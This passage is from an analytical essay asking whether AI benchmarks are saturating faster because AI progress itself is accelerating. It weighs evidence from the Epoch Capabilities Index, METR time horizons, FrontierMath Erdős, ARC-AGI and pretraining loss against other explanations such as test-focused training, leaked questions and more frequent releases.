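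The change from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 is still a single step, and it's the one where the format changed most. At the 85% threshold, the result also depends on the test setup. On the standard setup, ARC-AGI-3 could last longer than ARC-AGI-2 did if models take until the summer of 2027 to reach 85%, but that seems unlikely because Fable 5.2 already scores 79%.

Some evidence also suggests that, at least in mathematics, the versions fell quickly because models improved faster than the makers had planned for, and not simply because the makers set the difficulty too low. The mathematician Terence Tao thought the hardest of FrontierMath's original three tiers might remain too hard for AI for several years. Epoch AI once wrote that some Tier 4 problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades, but models had solved all of them within 14 months. These expectations are a poor substitute for measuring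 the gap at release, since even experts may misjudge what is hard for a machine.

FrontierMath's newest addition may break the pattern. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection, all unsolved when the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them. A model has $300 and 72 hours per problem and must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 at launch in September, and the other four models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets, which don't count towards the score, brought the total to 5 at a cost of over $220,000.

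A model would have to solve 58 of these problems to pass 85%. If none does so by August 2027, FrontierMath Erdős will have lasted longer than Tier 4. That wouldn't show that progress had slowed, because Tier 4's problems, unlike the new ones, already had known answers.

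## Is AI progress itself getting faster?

Models can solve a benchmark quickly because they are improving fast or because it was never far beyond their abilities. Checking whether they now improve faster requires a measure of pace that doesn't depend on how many benchmarks they have solved. Two such measures go back several years: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses many benchmarks to place models on one scale, and METR's estimates of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

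### The pace on the ECI

The frontier has risen by about 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Models that don't reason at length before answering improved by 6 points a year. To get these figures, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release and another to the 10 non-reasoning models that did so, starting with GPT-4 in March 2023.

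The line for reasoning models also starts higher. On 12 September 2024 it was at 137.3 and the other line was at 132.6, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace.

The estimate of the old pace depends on where the data begin. In an earlier analysis that went back to December 2021, Epoch AI found gains of about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The newer analysis begins with GPT-4, which was unusually good for its time, so progress in the two years after it looks slower.

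In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether the break was real. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, including a single straight line and several curves that keep getting steeper, and checked how well each predicted the following six months. It then added the next data point and repeated the test. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the ECI, METR's task lengths and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A single straight line did best on a measure based on WeirdML's machine-learning tasks.

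But on each of the three measures, some of the steepening curves predicted about as well as the two lines, so the data don't show whether the pace rose only once or is still rising. If it rose only once, benchmark lifetimes should shorten for a while and then level off. They would keep shrinking only if the pace kept rising or something else shortened them.

Reasoning may not fully explain the speedup either. In Epoch AI's list, the best non-reasoning model improved by 3 points a year between March 2023 and June 2024, but by about 11 points a year from then until February 2025. Epoch AI acknowledges that several things changed within a few months, including how much developers used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers.

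The latest results are above the trend. The line for reasoning models, extended to 9 November 2026, reaches about 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2, released that day, scored 174, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*. That is about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the interval. The previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169 in September, was also above the line, by about three points.

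Two high scores in a row suggest that the pace may have risen again, but a rate measured over a few months depends heavily on the dates chosen. The record rose at about 28 points a year between Claude Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, though it didn't rise at all between June and the end of August.

It shouldn't take long to find out whether AI progress is speeding up. Epoch AI reports that in tests on synthetic data, the method behind the ECI reliably detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. The tests assumed a sudden change, and a gradual one would probably take longer to detect.

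### The length of tasks

METR's 50% time horizon uses human working time instead of an abstract scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define it as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. They first timed people with relevant expertise on two existing collections of tasks and 66 new, shorter ones. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier.

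To estimate a model's horizon, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the equation as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where $p$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person $t$ minutes, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers estimated for each model. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes. A model with $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 0.6$ has a horizon of 32 minutes, and its chance on a task of 64 minutes is 35%.

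In March 2025, METR estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. By this measure, progress is roughly twice as fast as in the original estimate.

There is no sign that the doubling time is still falling. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published that January, had already estimated 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. The November figure is about 110 days. These estimates use different tasks, which can make a considerable difference. When METR updated its tasks for the January release, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the period was the same. (The update also covered fewer models.)

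Nguyen and Fithian found that, among METR's 228 tasks, those that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could exaggerate the speed-up, because the best models improved through this easier range around when progress seemed to accelerate. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had one of about an hour.

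But horizons kept growing quickly after that. METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, compared with 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet nine months earlier. That is one doubling every 3.7 months, entirely outside the easy stretch. The estimate for Opus 4.5 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes, but even the low end gives a doubling time of six months.

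Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the doubling time. If METR had overestimated every human time by a factor of two, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would be the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, treating the human times as uncertain, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

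A more serious doubt is whether the horizons apply to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio wouldn't affect the growth rate, but Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than projected from June to October 2026. Four months at one company is a short record, but it is a reason not to assume that progress on real work speeds up as much as progress on benchmark tasks.

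### How much shorter should lifetimes be?

If the gap to human level at release stays the same, the time to close it is inversely proportional to the pace of progress. The last column of this table is the author's own calculation, which applies that formula to the published estimates.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | Fall in time to human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, September 2026 analysis | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 57% |
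| ECI, earlier analysis | 8 points a year | 15 points a year | 47% |
| Time horizon, March 2025 and November 2026 | doubling every 7 months | doubling every 3.6 months | 49% |
| Time horizon, break in October 2024 | not given | 40% faster | 29% |

The last row uses a break that Epoch AI found in METR's data. Under the other three estimates, the faster pace would cut a benchmark's lifetime roughly in half. For example, a gap of 28 ECI points takes 4.7 years to close at 6 points a year and 2 years at 14.

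The time it takes to build a benchmark increases the effect. If a benchmark is planned with a gap of 28 points and takes six months to build, its lifetime after release falls from 4.2 years to 1.5, or by 64%.

This effect is large, but it can't explain the original saturation chart. AI systems had reached human level on all six of the chart's benchmarks by 2019, five years before the first reasoning models, and the ECI data don't go back that far. The time to human level also fell much more on that chart, from 18 years for MNIST to little more than one for GLUE. AI would have had to improve about 14 times as fast for a change in pace alone to explain that drop.

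The faster pace also explains only part of the drop in how long ARC-AGI versions last. The first lasted about five years and the third lasted five months on the more favourable setup, a twelvefold fall. If the pace roughly doubled, other causes must account for the remaining factor of five or six.

### Has there been more than one speed-up?

The strongest claim of a second speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The unredacted evidence includes scores on an internal version of the ECI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. *AI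 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

METR attributes most of the continued speed-up to AI doing AI research. If that is right, the pace could keep rising, because better models would speed up the research that produces the next ones. This is the clearest way benchmarks could keep saturating faster and faster. But Cotra also points out that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to speed up researchers more and more just to maintain the new pace.

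The blogger nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic reading in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread. On the public ECI, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may have done so later because it was later to adopt the same large-scale reinforcement learning. A comment in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) finds that METR's graph also fits a combination of a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and, after it, a pace 1.63 times as fast as before.

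Even if each company sped up only once, the frontier could speed up twice, because it also speeds up when a faster-improving company takes the lead. Suppose company A improves by 14 points a year, while company B starts 10 points behind but improves by 24. The frontier rises by 14 points in the first year, when A leads, and by 24 points a year after B overtakes it, even though neither company has changed its pace. This may partly explain why Fable 5.2 beat the trend, but GPT-6 Astra's score suggests that OpenAI was also ahead of the trend.

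AI progress can also be measured without benchmarks, using pretraining loss. Language models first learn to predict text, and this loss measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR analysed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year until February 2026 and by 17% a year after that.

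This evidence of acceleration is weaker than it sounds, because the ECI and METR's own index had no break at that time, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports. The loss also had no matching break in 2024, when the ECI sped up. This is probably because pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, as Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) notes. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

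The break in the loss trend may also be a one-off. The opening comment of *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the new rate partly reflects catching up. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, perhaps because it had already been falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

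### Can scores in arbitrary units show acceleration?

Some critics think charts of benchmark scores can't show whether progress is speeding up, because the scores have no natural unit. Suppose a benchmark of 300 problems contains 60 that depend on the same trick. A model that learns the trick gains 20 percentage points at once. If the makers had included only 6 such problems and replaced the other 54 with problems the model still can't solve, the same model would have gained 2 points. The size of the jump depends on which problems the makers chose as well as on the model's progress.

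Combining many benchmarks doesn't necessarily solve this. Benchmark makers respond to the same models and often test similar skills, so twenty benchmarks with the same trend may provide only a few independent pieces of evidence. The ECI has this weakness too, because its scale depends on which benchmarks exist and which of them Epoch AI includes. If that selection stretched the scale above 130 points, progress would seem to accelerate once the best models passed 130.

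If part of the scale is stretched, every company's models should seem to improve faster when they reach it. In Epoch AI's list, OpenAI's best model went from 129 to 147 in about eight months, between August 2024 and April 2025. Anthropic's went from 130 to 147 in fifteen months, between June 2024 and September 2025. The two companies covered almost the same range, so the scale alone can't explain how fast OpenAI's models improved. Some stretching is still possible, and it could affect the comparison between the pace before 130 and the pace after it.

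The critics who raise this problem have fewer objections to time horizons, because minutes and hours mean something outside the test. I think this helps less than it seems to, because Nguyen and Fithian's results show that minutes are an uneven measure of difficulty for AI.

The better argument for a real speed-up is that the ECI, time horizons and mathematics scores all began rising faster at about the same time. These measures aren't fully independent, however, since all three draw heavily on programming or mathematics.

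### Other reasons for faster gains

Changes in how developers train, test and release models can also make scores rise faster. Some of these changes are real progress, and others only affect the measurement.

**Training for the test.** Epoch AI notes that developers have deliberately worked on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. This makes them good subjects for reinforcement learning. WeirdML, the measure without a speed-up, gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, which hasn't been the focus of recent training. (It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a break.)

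METR's November update gives similar evidence. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A model that can solve new mathematics problems after training on mathematics has made real progress in mathematics, though not necessarily in anything else. Practice with one benchmark's format counts as progress only if it also helps on other tasks. Such practice can saturate that benchmark very quickly while frontier models' overall rate of improvement stays the same.

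**Leaked questions.** Higher scores from memorised answers aren't progress. But leaks would explain shrinking benchmark lifetimes only if questions now leaked sooner or models made more use of leaked ones. Leaks should matter most for benchmarks that have been public for years, and less for those that models solve within five months. Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping test questions private gave benchmarks no measurable protection against saturation, which suggests that leaks aren't the main cause. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.4 Pro did not do significantly better on the problems OpenAI could see than on those it couldn't.

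Reasoning models can spend far more computation on an answer than earlier models, which probably explains a good part of the acceleration in 2024. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 took eleven months, while at the old pace of 6 points a year it would have taken more than three and a half years. Lorica credits much of this gain to reinforcement learning, which also teaches models to use long answers well. METR suspects that models differ in how well they use extra output, and that improving this skill can raise benchmark scores even when the pretraining loss barely changes.

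Solving a problem that no earlier model could solve at any price is real progress, but if an old model could have solved it with a bigger budget, the higher score mostly reflects spending. Separating the two requires comparing old and new models at the same cost per question. It's also unclear how long gains from spending can last, because raising the budget tenfold every year would soon become very expensive.

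For many benchmarks, a research team once had to build or adapt a system before there was anything to test. Today a company can release one general model, and people can test it on dozens of benchmarks the same week, including ones its developers never thought about.

The generality of these models is a major advance, but some of the time it saves is time when nobody was trying to solve the benchmark. If a system capable of matching people on a benchmark existed in 2012 but nobody tested it until 2014, the benchmark's measured lifetime was two years too long. Removing such delays shortens measured lifetimes even if the best systems improve no faster. There seem to be no good estimates of how long these delays used to be, so they could explain anywhere from a little to much of the difference in lifetime between old and new benchmarks.

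**Record-setting models now come out more often**, which shortens the wait for one good enough to solve a given benchmark. On an average day between March 2023 and September 2024, the next record was about four months away, as calculated from the dates in Epoch AI's list. Between September 2024 and June 2026, it was about one month away. Shorter waits alone could take up to about three months off a benchmark's lifetime.

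More frequent releases don't explain the higher pace on the ECI. Epoch AI repeated its analysis with daily values, interpolated linearly between records, so that periods with many releases wouldn't count for more, and its main conclusions held. A difference of three months hardly matters for a benchmark that lasts four years, but it can be a large part of the difference between one that lasts nine months and one that lasts six.
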